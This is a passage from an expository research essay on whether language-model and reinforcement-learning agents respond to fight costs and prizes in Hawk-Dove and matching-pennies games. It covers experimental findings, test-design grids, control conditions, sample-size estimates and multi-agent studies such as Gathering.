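| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
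| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |

As Row, every model chose Top more often as its own prize grew. Foster summarises this response as the slope of the share choosing Top against the logarithm of the multiplier. Equilibrium predicts a slope of zero, but the models' slopes run from 0.33 to 0.36, or roughly 24 percentage points for each doubling of the prize. The slope doesn't show how uneven the rise was. Five of the models went from about half Top at a multiplier of 2 to nearly all Top at 4, which left almost no room to rise at 8, and only Gemini rose in two steps.

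When a model plays Column, its own payoffs never change, so any change in its play is a response to the opponent's prize. Most of the models responded in the right direction. Haiku, Gemma, Qwen and Gemini played Left much less often when the multiplier rose from 2 to 4, but barely changed their play at 8, where the equilibrium share of Left halves again. Luna changed its play more gradually. Nemotron hardly changed its play because it nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Haiku and Gemma came close to the equilibrium frequencies, but Foster's tests reject equilibrium for every model in both roles at both higher multipliers.

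Reasoning seems to create much of this pattern. Foster also made the three open-weight models answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. As Row, Gemma still responded to its own prize, with a slope of 0.34. The slopes for Qwen and Nemotron were 0.12 and 0.03, neither clearly different from zero, so the own-payoff effect in these two models comes from reasoning. As Column, they also responded little to Row's prize.

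In Foster's $100 games, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its Row replies at a multiplier of 4 and in 27 percent at 8. The experiment was evidently in at least one model's training data, so that model's similarity to the student subjects may be partly due to memorization.

### Working out the mix and then picking one action

Foster read 68 replies, drawn at random from chosen groups, to see how the models got from their reasoning to a choice. Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium correctly in all 16 and all 12 of their replies, respectively, but then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. For 65 of the 72 versions of the Row prompt at the two higher multipliers, Gemma chose Top in all 40 replies.

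The near-equilibrium results for Haiku and Gemma as Column also look less impressive given the reasons in the sampled replies. Haiku chose Right because Right has the larger weight in the equilibrium mix, or Left because Left offers higher joint earnings. Gemma gave similar reasons, and neither model simulated a random draw to choose between the two moves. The overall frequency was near equilibrium because some replies followed one argument and some the other, and it could easily have been different.

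In a single game, a player loses nothing by picking one action if the opponent mixes as equilibrium requires, because both actions have the same expected payoff. Nobody can tell from one choice of Top whether it was random. Picking one action becomes a problem over repeated games, when opponents can learn to predict it. People who each settle on a definite choice do so for different reasons, so an opponent who meets a stranger is still uncertain what they will choose. But when thousands of users delegate to the same model, their choices all come from the same reasoning, and an opponent who has met the model a few times can predict what the next copy will do. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain from this by choosing the opponent's best fixed action from half of the replies to a prompt and testing it on the other half. Depending on the model, the opponent's payoff was between 16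 and 56 percent higher than in equilibrium.

In a second experiment, with no opponent and no prizes, Foster told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen picked the more likely letter every time, Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840. Showing a model its earlier choices did not produce independent draws. When asked for an even split, five of the six got close to it by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, a pattern that is easy to predict.

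If this carries over to Hawk-Dove, a model that correctly calculated a Hawk probability of 0.4 would never attack, and one that calculated 0.8 would always attack. The attack rate would jump from 0 to 100 percent as the calculated probability passed one half. An experimenter could mistake this for best-response play against a predictable opponent, which produces the same jump at a different point.

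### What a random-number tool changes

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, they drew a number almost every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. The models can therefore carry out a mix if they know which one to play and have a source of randomness.

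In the game, the result depended on whether they used the tool. The table gives Row's choices at a multiplier of 8, in percent.

| | Decisions with a random draw | Top without the tool | Top with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98 | 95.0 | 55.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92 | 96.9 | 52.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80 | 97.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 55 | 99.4 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38 | 98.9 | 78.1 |
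| Gemma 4 | 1 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Gemma drew a number in 98 percent of its decisions in the symmetric game and almost never as Row once the prize had grown. It randomised when neither action looked better and stopped when its own payoffs seemed to favour one. Drawing a number also did not guarantee the right mix. Nemotron used the tool in more than 90 percent of its Column decisions at a multiplier of 8 but still chose Left 31 percent of the time, where equilibrium requires 12.5 percent. Even when the models had the tool, an opponent could gain 4 to 14 percent against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron, while Foster found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna. He notes that the comparison is not a pure test of randomness, because the prompt with the tool also describes it, and that description may itself suggest that randomising is a good idea.

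### Is an own-payoff effect a mistake?

Against a perfect equilibrium opponent, Row can do as it likes, since Top and Bottom pay the same. Against anyone else, one of them is better. At a multiplier of 8, Top is the better reply if Column chooses Left more than 12.5 percent of the time. Goeree and Holt's Column players chose it 16 percent of the time, so Top was worth about 85 cents on average and Bottom about 74. The students who ignored equilibrium made the right choice against the people in the room. (The margin was thin. If 25 students played Column, as in the symmetric game, 16 percent is four of them, and with three the better choice would have been Bottom.)

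Quantal response equilibrium, the model of noisy choice that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed, describes play among such imperfect opponents. Each player has a correct view of how often the other errs. In Hawk-Dove, the probability of Hawk is

1/(1 + e^(−d/λ))

where d is how much more Hawk pays than Dove, given the other player's actual choice probabilities, and λ is the noise parameter.

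With a prize of 4 and a noise level of 5, lowering B's fight cost from 10 to 5 raises B's probability of playing Hawk from 48 to 54 percent and lowers A's from 48 to 46 percent. At a noise level of 1, B plays Hawk about 85 percent of the time and A about 9 percent. When players make ordinary mistakes, then, the prediction for this game is the intuitive one, that the player with the lower fight cost plays Hawk more often, and it comes close to the settled roles that risk dominance selects. Scoring an agent in A's position against the mixed equilibrium's 80 percent would penalise it for responding sensibly to an opponent who makes mistakes.

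Quantal response also explains the direction of the own-payoff effect in matching pennies, but not its full size. At a multiplier of 8, it predicts that Row will choose Top at most about 85 percent of the time, whatever the noise level, if both players are equally noisy and care only about their average payoff. The students and all six models chose Top well above that rate. Goeree and Holt attribute such results to people's noisy attempts to think through what others will do. In the simplest version, a player assumes that the opponent picks at random. At a multiplier of 8, a Row player who assumes this expects 4.5 times the base prize from Top and 1.5 times from Bottom, so always chooses Top. In Foster's sample, five of the six Qwen replies as Row used this assumption.

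The assumption is reasonable about a stranger but wrong about some of these models. At a multiplier of 8, Top is the better reply to Haiku, Luna, Gemma and Nemotron as Column. At 4, Top is better only if Column chooses Left more than 25 percent of the time, which makes it the better reply only to Luna and Nemotron. Yet five of the six models chose Top at least 97 percent of the time. Gemini is the clearest case of inconsistency. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize and always chose Right, but as Row, it usually judged that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. Against itself at a multiplier of 8, Gemini as Row would earn the base prize nearly every time, when Bottom would have earned it twice as much.

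Foster's results apply only partly to conflict, because he changed only a prize and the game has no fight cost. They suggest that current models respond differently depending on whose payoff has changed, respond strongly to changes in their own, and have trouble mixing strategies without a tool. These tendencies could do less harm in an unequal Hawk-Dove game than in matching pennies, where no pair of fixed moves is stable. If A holds back because its own fight cost is high and B attacks because its own is low, they reach an equilibrium without fighting. This works only because the players are unequal. If both prizes rise from 4 to 8 and the fight cost stays at 10 for each player, two agents that each respond to their own prize will both attack, and each will lose 1 on average, whereas two Doves would each have gained 4.

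## How can a test tell a response to incentives from a fixed habit?

An agent may give way in a Hawk-Dove game because the fight cost is high, because it expects its opponent to attack, or because it gives way whatever the payoffs are. An experimenter who doesn't know what the agent expects can't tell these explanations apart. The simplest remedy is to have the agent play against a computer program that attacks with a fixed probability, q, and to tell the agent what q is.

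### An opponent whose behaviour the agent knows

If the program plays Hawk with probability q, Hawk's average payoff minus Dove's is (V − qC)/2, the same difference that gave the mixed equilibrium, with q in place of p. Hawk therefore has the higher average payoff exactly when V exceeds qC. With a prize of 4 and a q of 0.5, the agent should switch from Hawk to Dove once the fight cost passes 8. Dove averages 1 at any fight cost, while Hawk averages 1.5 at a cost of 6 and 0.5 at a cost of 10.

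The agent doesn't have to choose between equilibria or randomise, so language models' difficulty with randomising doesn't matter here. A program that always attacked would also give a definite answer, but the switch point would be at C = V, where the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Setting q to 0.5 keeps the switch point well inside Hawk-Dove.

Researchers already use scripted opponents. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), models played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses scripted opponents so that every model faces the same behaviour.

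Announcing q matters because inferring it from past moves is a separate skill. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four language models in games where only one action is right against a given opponent. In one game, an all-pay auction, the models made exactly the right bid in 54 to 92.5 percent of trials when the prompt described how the opponent reasons. When they had to infer the opponent's behaviour from 30 past bids, they did so in only 10 to 18 percent, although most of the misses were close. An experimenter who supplied only past moves could therefore mistake poor inference for indifference to the payoffs.

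The prompt should also say that the program doesn't react to the agent. When Zhang and Sarkar showed the models the past moves of an opponent that did no strategic reasoning, the models identified its behaviour correctly but then reasoned several steps too far.

The prompt should also include a line stating that nobody receives the program's points. If the agent attacks, the two sides together earn V − qC on average, and if it gives way they earn V. A model that cares about joint earnings should therefore always play Dove, and its response curve would look like a fixed habit. This could happen, since some of the models in Foster's matching-pennies experiment settled close decisions by joint earnings.

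An agent trained by reward can't read an announcement, so the experimenter can instead train a new policy against the same program at each fight cost, or include the fight cost and q in the agent's observations and vary both during training.

### A grid with cells on both sides of the switch point

The smallest useful grid changes one feature at a time. The last two columns of the table follow from (V − qC)/2, using the agent's own fight cost.

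| Cell | Prize | Agent's fight cost | Program's fight cost | q | Hawk's average payoff minus Dove's | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Hawk |
| Both costs up | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Dove |
| Both costs up, larger prize | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Hawk |
| Only the agent's cost up | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Dove |
| Only the program's cost up | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Hawk |
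| Both costs up, rarer attacks | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | +0.5 | Hawk |

A wrong choice loses half a point in every cell, so if the agent makes more mistakes in one cell than another, the reason can't be that a mistake there loses fewer points.

The grid needs cells on both sides of the switch point because a fixed habit can happen to match the right answer. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model playing repeated games against an opponent that moved at random identified the opponent's type only 26 percent of the time but chose the best action with probability 0.87. The best reply to a random opponent was to defect every time, and the model already tended to defect when it was unsure.

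The row with rarer attacks is easy to leave out, but only that change in q shows whether the agent took the opponent's behaviour into account. Against a fixed program, an agent that looks only at its own payoffs and assumes every opponent is equally likely to attack or not will be right in all the other rows. The own-payoff effect, a departure from equilibrium in matching pennies, is the correct response here.

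A response curve needs more values of C, such as 5, 7, 9, 12 and 20. Including 8 is also useful because Hawk and Dove have the same average payoff there, so any consistent preference must come from something else.

Whether an agent switches from Hawk to Dove as the fight cost rises is more informative than the exact cost at which it switches. At a cost of 7, Hawk yields either 4 or −1.5 and Dove yields either 2 or 0. Hawk has the higher average, 1.25 against 1, but a cautious agent could reasonably prefer Dove. An agent that switches at 6.5 is still responding to the fight cost.

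The same design works for a contest. Suppose the prize is 100, effort costs 1 per unit and the experimenter announces that the opponent will exert 25 units. The agent's best reply is also 25 units. It falls to about 10.4 if the agent's unit cost doubles, and rises to about 45.7 if the prize doubles instead. Because the agent chooses an amount of effort, the experimenter can measure how far each choice is from the best reply as well as whether it moved in the right direction.

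The prompt should avoid the names and numbers of textbook games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on textbook games but a 34 percent success rate on random, unnamed two-action games. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the solutions of familiar games instead of computing them, and proposes testing this by rewording the game. Zhang and Sarkar cite work by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the textbook strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs to make it wrong. In an aggression test, a model that did this would appear not to respond to incentives, even if it could have solved an unfamiliar version of the game.

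### Control cells that should change nothing

Multiplying every payoff by 100 changes the units but not the incentives. The experimenter should do this on both sides of the switch point, using a prize of 400 with a fight cost of 600 in one test and 1,000 in the other. An agent that gives way whenever it sees large numbers would choose correctly at 1,000, so only the test at 600 would show its mistake.

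For a fair comparison, the cells should differ only in their payoffs. Han and colleagues ran each game at every payoff scale with the same instructions and requested the same random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random sampling. Their software released the data for analysis only if every cell held the same number of games and the recorded payoffs matched the intended scale.

Swapping the labels or the order of the actions shouldn't change the agent's behavior either. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) formally defines two descriptions as presenting the same game if renaming the actions turns one payoff table into the other.

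Foster's experiment shows how misleading a test can be without this control. He wrote 12 versions of each prompt by using three pairs of letters as labels (J and F, K and Q, W and Z), assigning each pair to the two actions both ways round, and listing the actions in both orders. In the symmetric game, all six models chose Top about half the time as Row when they reasoned before answering, as equilibrium predicts. But they were following the order of the actions in the prompt rather than mixing. Gemma chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432, and each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. The pooled share was near one half only because Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts. With only one version of the prompt, he would have measured a share close to 0 or 100 percent.

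When the models reasoned, the order in which the prompt listed the actions mattered mainly where the payoffs gave them no reason to prefer either one. Gemma followed the order more often when it had to answer at once. Under that condition, in the $100 games, Gemma playing as Row chose Top every time the prompt listed it first and never when it was listed second. This happened both in the symmetric game and after Foster doubled Row's prize for Top and Left. When he doubled that prize again, Gemma chose Top in 92 percent of replies. A habit can therefore survive a modest change in payoffs and give way to a large one, which is a reason to include some fight costs far from the switch point.

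A test needs to swap the actions' labels and their order separately to show which one affects a model's choice. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that their models were much more likely to choose the better action when it was labelled A than when it was labelled B. When they rearranged the labels, the preference followed the letter A, not the first position. Foster avoided A and B, but Nemotron, when answering immediately, was still 48 percentage points more likely to choose an action when it was labelled Z instead of W.

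The experimenter should also repeat the baseline condition unchanged, because the difference between two identical runs shows how much variation to expect when no payoff has changed. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of how wording affects language models in a social-deduction game, includes such a repeat. Its model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the output.

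Unusable replies can also make a fixed habit look like a response to incentives. In an early run, Foster's length limit cut off 285 of Qwen's 3,024 replies, nearly all of them in the games with higher multipliers. Discarding them would have removed data mostly from the games where he was looking for a change, so he doubled the limit. Han and colleagues ask again when they can't interpret a reply, and record a defection after three failures. If an aggression test recorded such failures as attacks, and longer numbers caused more of them, the attack rate would rise with the payoffs even if the agent weren't responding to incentives.

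### Checking what the agent has understood

An agent that attacks at a fight cost of 10 may have misread the payoffs. The experimenter can ask it what it would receive in each of the four outcomes and how often it expects the program to attack. Asking in separate conversations is safer, because the questions could change the choice. Sobotka and colleagues found that models chose quite differently once the prompt contained an estimate of the opponent's strategy.

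Researchers can use the answers to score each choice twice, against the true q and against the q the agent stated. If an agent states 0.3 when the prompt gave 0.5 and then attacks at a cost of 10, it has misjudged the opponent but responded correctly to its own belief. If it states 0.5 and attacks anyway, it has chosen the wrong action for what it believes.

Sobotka and colleagues often found that second kind of failure in three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played random two-action games against opponents with fixed but undisclosed strategies, and answered with a single letter. The researchers estimated each model's belief about its opponent from the model's internal activity, then computed the best response to that belief. In about 95 percent of games, that response would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play. The researchers found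 the same pattern with the beliefs that the models stated in words.

Models that reason before answering seem to do better. In Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, actions almost always matched stated beliefs when the prompt described the opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least accurate of the four models, erred by stopping its reasoning one level short. Sobotka and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 mini's gap between belief and action largely closed in two-action games but reopened in three-action games.

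A score of this kind needs a comparison with chance. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports how often each model agrees with the best response, alongside the agreement expected by chance. In the grid above, a coin flip is right half the time, but an agent that always attacks is right in four of the six cells. A score of 67 percent would therefore be no evidence that an agent responds to incentives.

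### Why self-play comes second

After the agent has played against the program, the experimenter can repeat the same payoffs in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the agent. The experimenter can no longer announce q, because it now depends on what the agent does. At least three different curves are then defensible.

If both copies play the mixed equilibrium, the aggression rate falls from 67 percent at a fight cost of 6 to 40 percent at a cost of 10. If they settle into roles, one attacking and the other giving way, the combined rate is 50 percent at both costs. An agent might also reason that its copy will make the same choice. It would then compare two Hawks, who get (V − C)/2 each, with two Doves, who get V/2 each, and play Dove at every positive fight cost.

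A flat curve in self-play is therefore weak evidence of habit. A falling curve is also hard to interpret, because a higher cost makes the copy less likely to attack too, which gives the agent a reason to attack more. If the agent has already switched correctly against the program, the experimenter knows that it can respond to the fight cost, and can use the self-play result to study how it deals with its copy. Self-play also shows how much damage copies of an agent would do to each other, which the test against a program can't show.

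### Four measures

Slope is the change in the aggression rate divided by the change in the payoff. In the grid, a perfect agent's aggression rate falls from 100 to 0 percent as the fight cost rises from 6 to 10, a slope of −25 percentage points per point of cost. If the experimenter had used costs of 4 and 12, the same agent's slope would be −12.5. A slope therefore means little unless one compares it with the best possible slope on the same grid.

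The share of correct switches is the fraction of decision pairs in which the agent plays Hawk where Hawk has the higher payoff and Dove where Dove does. Each pair has one decision on each side of the switch point, with the same labels and order. The share of wrong-signed changes is the fraction of pairs in which the agent does the reverse. An agent that flips a coin gets 25 percent on both, so neither share means much alone. If the decisions are independent, the share of correct switches minus the share of wrong-signed changes equals the difference between the two aggression rates.

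Payoff lost is the average payoff of the best response minus the average payoff of the action the agent chose. It weights mistakes by their consequences, so a wrong choice barely counts at a fight cost of 7.9 but counts heavily at 20. Sobotka and colleagues express the same idea as the fraction of the possible improvement over random choice that an agent earns, which was 34.4 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

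### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose the aggression rate is really 50 percent in one cell and 60 percent in another. The usual approximation for the number of independent decisions needed in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4]/(0.6 − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives 384, and a slightly different version gives 388, so about 390 decisions per cell is a sensible target. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, to about 1,560 for a shift from 50 to 55 percent. Detecting a shift from 90 to 10 percent would take about ten decisions per cell.

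Foster collected 1,440 replies per multiplier and role from each open-weight model, which gave him about an 88 percent chance of detecting a rate five percentage points above or below one half. Comparing one rate with a known value takes fewer decisions than comparing two measured rates. He collected 360 from each commercial model, so those rates have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

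All of this assumes that decisions are independent, but in a repeated game each choice depends on earlier rounds. If a game has ten rounds and the correlation between any two choices in it is 0.5, its ten decisions provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The experimenter would need about 215 games per cell, or 2,150 decisions, to match 390 independent decisions. Han and colleagues collected 200,000 decisions from 10,000 games. For one model in one language at one payoff scale, they had 800 decisions from 40 games.

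Replies may still not be independent even when each comes from a fresh conversation. When Gemma played Row at the two higher multipliers, it gave the same answer in all 40 replies to most of Foster's prompt versions, so the last 39 replies to each of those versions added almost no information. Foster therefore treated replies to the same version as a group when he estimated his slopes. An experimenter who can collect 390 decisions will usually learn more from ten replies to each of 39 prompt versions than from 390 replies to one version. For agents trained by reward, the independent unit is the training run, because a thousand games with one frozen policy show only what that policy does.

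### Three invented agents

The figures below are invented. They show the aggression rates, in percent, that three agents might produce against the program, with 390 independent decisions in each cell.

| Cell | Best response | Responsive | Fixed | Number-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Hawk | 92 | 61 | 85 |
| Both costs up | Dove | 11 | 60 | 40 |
| Both costs up, larger prize | Hawk | 90 | 62 | 33 |
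| Only the agent's cost up | Dove | 10 | 61 | 55 |
| Only the program's cost up | Hawk | 91 | 59 | 57 |
| Both costs up, rarer attacks | Hawk | 88 | 60 | 41 |
| Baseline, all payoffs × 100 | Hawk | 93 | 60 | 4 |
| Both costs up, all payoffs × 100 | Dove | 12 | 61 | 3 |

The measures for the same invented data, with the pairs treated as independent, are:

| Measure | Perfect agent | Responsive | Fixed | Number-driven |
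|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope as both costs rise from 6 to 10 (points per unit of cost) | −25 | −20 | 0 | −11 |
| Correct switches when both costs rise | 100% | 82% | 24% | 51% |
| Wrong-signed changes when both costs rise | 0% | 1% | 23% | 6% |
| Correct switches when the prize rises | 100% | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong-signed changes when the prize rises | 0% | 1% | 23% | 27% |
| Average payoff lost, first six cells | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

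The fixed agent's rates differ by at most 3 points between cells. With this many decisions, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 7 points, so these differences are not evidence of a response. The agent switches correctly in about a quarter of the pairs because it attacks at random 60 percent of the time.

The number-driven agent looks fairly sensible when both fight costs rise. But when the prize grows, its aggression rate drops from 40 to 33 percent, though it should go up. Raising only the program's fight cost, which doesn't change the best response, lowers the agent's rate by 28 points, and multiplying the baseline payoffs by 100 lowers it by 81. The agent loses exactly as much payoff as the fixed agent, so an experimenter who reported only payoff loss couldn't tell the two apart.

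## Do agents trained by reward fight less when fighting costs more?

The natural way to test agents trained by reward is to train separate ones under different fight costs and compare how often they attack. Leibo and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with the game Gathering. Their agents attacked more when "conflict cost", the time a tagged player spends out of the game, was higher. A longer removal also makes attacks more rewarding, so attacking more can be a sensible response.

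### Scarcity and removal time in Gathering

Each player was a deep Q-network, a neural network that took in a view of the nearby grid and estimated the future reward from each action. The player took either the action with the highest estimate or a random one. The share of random actions fell from all of them at the start of training to one in ten by the end. Two of these networks learned at the same time, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. Players gained or lost no points for hitting a rival, so their only reason to fire the beam was to have the apples to themselves.

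Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to regrow and how long a player stayed out after two hits from a beam. They trained new agents under each combination for 40,000 games of 1,000 steps each, then measured how often the agents fired the beam. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so where apples were plentiful or removals were short. The differences appeared early in training, and any later changes in the rate were almost always increases. The rates are reported only in a graph, so the experiment is better evidence on the direction of the response than on its size.

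It makes sense that agents attack more when apples are scarce. When apples regrow faster than one player can pick them, a player gains almost nothing by removing a rival, because the rival takes nothing that the player could have had. Leibo and colleagues found that even their most far-sighted agents did not learn to attack in such conditions. But scarcity probably also reduces what a player gives up by attacking, since a player waiting for apples to regrow loses nothing by firing, and the measure counts every shot, including misses. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the increase in attacks came from the larger gain from removing a rival.

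### Why a longer removal makes attacking pay

Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.2 apples regrow per step and two players each collect half of them, or 0.1 per step. A player that removes its rival also collects the rival's share. The attacker spends 10 steps lining up two hits and picks nothing during that time, so it gives up 1 apple.

| Steps the victim stays out | Apples the victim loses | Extra apples for the attacker | Attacker's cost of aiming | Attacker's net gain |
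|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

An agent that maximises its reward should attack more as removals get longer, because attacking isn't worthwhile when a removal lasts 5 steps but is very profitable when it lasts 100.

Longer removals also make it worse to be removed by the rival. A player can protect itself for a while by removing the rival, but not by holding fire, so the greater danger is another reason to shoot first. Leibo and colleagues found something similar when they matched aggressive and peaceful policies against each other. Two aggressive players tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never had them to itself. Most of the settings that produced a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. In Hawk-Dove terms, the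 fight cost was still below the prize, and theory predicts no drop in aggression in that range.

The value of a longer removal also depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. The default agents discounted rewards by 1 percent for each step of delay. At that rate, the 10 extra apples in the bottom row are worth about 6.3 apples now. At 10 percent per step, they would be worth about 1, and a longer removal would add almost nothing. This is consistent with the paper's other finding that agents that discounted the future less attacked more. Two agents could respond differently to the same change in "conflict cost" because they discount the future at different rates.

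*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents shaped by evolution rather than trained by reward. Agents that gather enough food reproduce, and their offspring inherit slightly altered neural networks. An agent can kill another and eat what it was carrying. Halving the damage of an attack from 10 health points, enough to kill any agent, to 5 considerably reduced both attacks per agent and kills per attack. A further cut to 2.5 made little additional difference. There were four runs per setting. The result has the same confound as Gathering, because less harmful attacks were also less profitable. The experiment also varied only the attacker's strength, not what an attack cost the attacker.

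### Charging for each shot

A cleaner manipulation would keep the removal time at 25 steps and deduct c points from a player for each shot. Attackers would then lose more points by firing, while the victim's loss and the attacker's extra apples stayed the same. With the figures above, an attacker with perfect aim needs two shots and makes a net gain if 2c is less than 1.5, so c must be below 0.75. If half the shots miss, c must be below 0.375. The experimenter would need to test values of c above and below the threshold for the agents' accuracy.

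Most of the software for this already exists. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses Gathering with a 25-step removal, and Cleanup, a game about keeping a river clean. Its version of Cleanup includes a beam for fining other players, like the one in Hughes and colleagues' experiment, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. An experimenter could vary the shooter's loss and keep the target's fixed. This would test fight cost in only one of its three meanings, as points deducted for every attack. To imitate the Hawk-Dove cost instead, the game would have to deduct points only when two players hit each other within a few steps.

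A charge per shot may keep agents from learning how to use the beam. Gathering has eight actions, so a player acting at random fires about 125 times in a 1,000-step game. At half a point per shot, it loses over 60 points, probably long before it has learned to aim. It may well stop firing for good, even if accurate attacks would have increased its total reward. Aiming does seem hard to learn, since larger neural networks produced more aggressive agents in Leibo and colleagues' Gathering experiments. In their second game, Wolfpack, where two players hunt together and cooperation is the harder skill, larger networks produced more cooperation. A fall in the attack rate under a charge could therefore mean that attacks no longer increase total reward, or that the agents never learned to carry them out. Training agents without a charge until they can aim, and only then introducing it, would help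 to distinguish these explanations.

### Conflict over a shared stock

Agents can stop using the beam early and start using it again later. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve deep Q-learning agents on a map where apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. If the agents strip an area bare, nothing regrows there until the next game. A single hit with the beam removes a player for 25 steps. Neither player directly gains or loses reward from the hit.

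Over about the first 900 games, the agents learned not to use the beam because it brought them no benefit. They also got so good at harvesting that they exhausted the apples partway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per game as they had when acting at random. They began attacking each other once apples were scarce, because removing a rival then left more for the attacker. Later they learned to attack when apples were more plentiful too. Harvests recovered as the fighting spread, since fewer players were picking at any moment. In a comparison without the beam, the agents were much more likely to exhaust the apples.

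The rules never changed during this experiment, so the rise in aggression followed a change in what attacking was worth. Attacks also spread to times of plenty, and reward estimates suggest that this happened because attacking still benefited the agents, not out of habit. Late in training, Perolat and colleagues estimated how much reward agents would get from a policy that attacks and from one that does not. Attacking brought an agent more reward no matter how many others attacked, although the group as a whole got the most reward when seven agents held back. The experiment supports the idea that trained agents respond to what they can gain by fighting, but it did not test fight cost, because a removal always lasted 25 steps.

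The researchers also ran a version in which only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did.

### Hawk-Dove with 200,000 learners

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) comes closest to a direct test, using the Hawk-Dove table itself. It simulates 200,000 learners that meet in random pairs and adjust their strategies after every encounter. The payoffs are the usual ones for a prize of 2, and two Hawks who meet each get a negative payoff, f. The fight cost is then 2 − 2f, so the equilibrium share of Hawk is 1/(1 − f), which is 50 percent when f is −1 and 25 percent when f is −3.

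The learners follow the policy gradient, a rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to how much it improves the expected payoff. Suppose a learner plays Hawk with probability p and the population does so with probability q. For this game, the rule changes the learner's preference for Hawk in proportion to

p(1 − p)(V − qC)/2

The last part is the familiar difference between Hawk's payoff and Dove's, so the average attack rate should move towards V/C.

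In the simulation, the average settled at the mixed equilibrium. Bouteiller and colleagues also plotted the final average for a range of costs and report that population averages ended near an equilibrium throughout. This is direct evidence that reward learning can produce the right average response to a real fight cost, but the conditions were very favourable. The simulation calculates each learner's expected payoff exactly from the table, so no learner has to aim a beam or find out by trial what a fight costs.

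Most individual learners ended up playing almost pure Hawk or almost pure Dove, as many of the students in Oprea and colleagues' experiment seemed to do. The average rate of Hawk play matched the equilibrium because the learners kept meeting new opponents. The researchers note that if the same pairs met every time, each pair would settle into one Hawk and one Dove, and the average would be 50 percent.

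Deep Q-learning agents can settle into such roles in a richer setting. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid without colliding. Although their starting positions were symmetric, one learned to go straight to its goal and the other to step aside or wait. Whichever agent found the reward first took the aggressive role. The collision penalty was large and stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents respond to cost. Even with a higher penalty, the pair could reasonably keep behaving the same way.

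How often agents fight also depends on the learning rule. Bouteiller and colleagues tested LOLA, a method in which each learner predicts how its opponent is about to learn and tries to exploit that. When a LOLA learner trained against itself, it played Hawk 70 percent of the time. This is not an equilibrium, and both sides got lower rewards than they would have at equilibrium. In the large population, the average returned to equilibrium, but more slowly than with the simpler rule.

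### Training new agents versus changing the cost for one agent

All of these comparisons between settings use separately trained or evolved agents, so they don't show whether one trained agent fights less when the cost goes up. A learner in Bouteiller and colleagues' simulation is just a set of preferences over two actions, so if the experimenter stopped its learning and tripled the fight cost, it would attack exactly as often as before.

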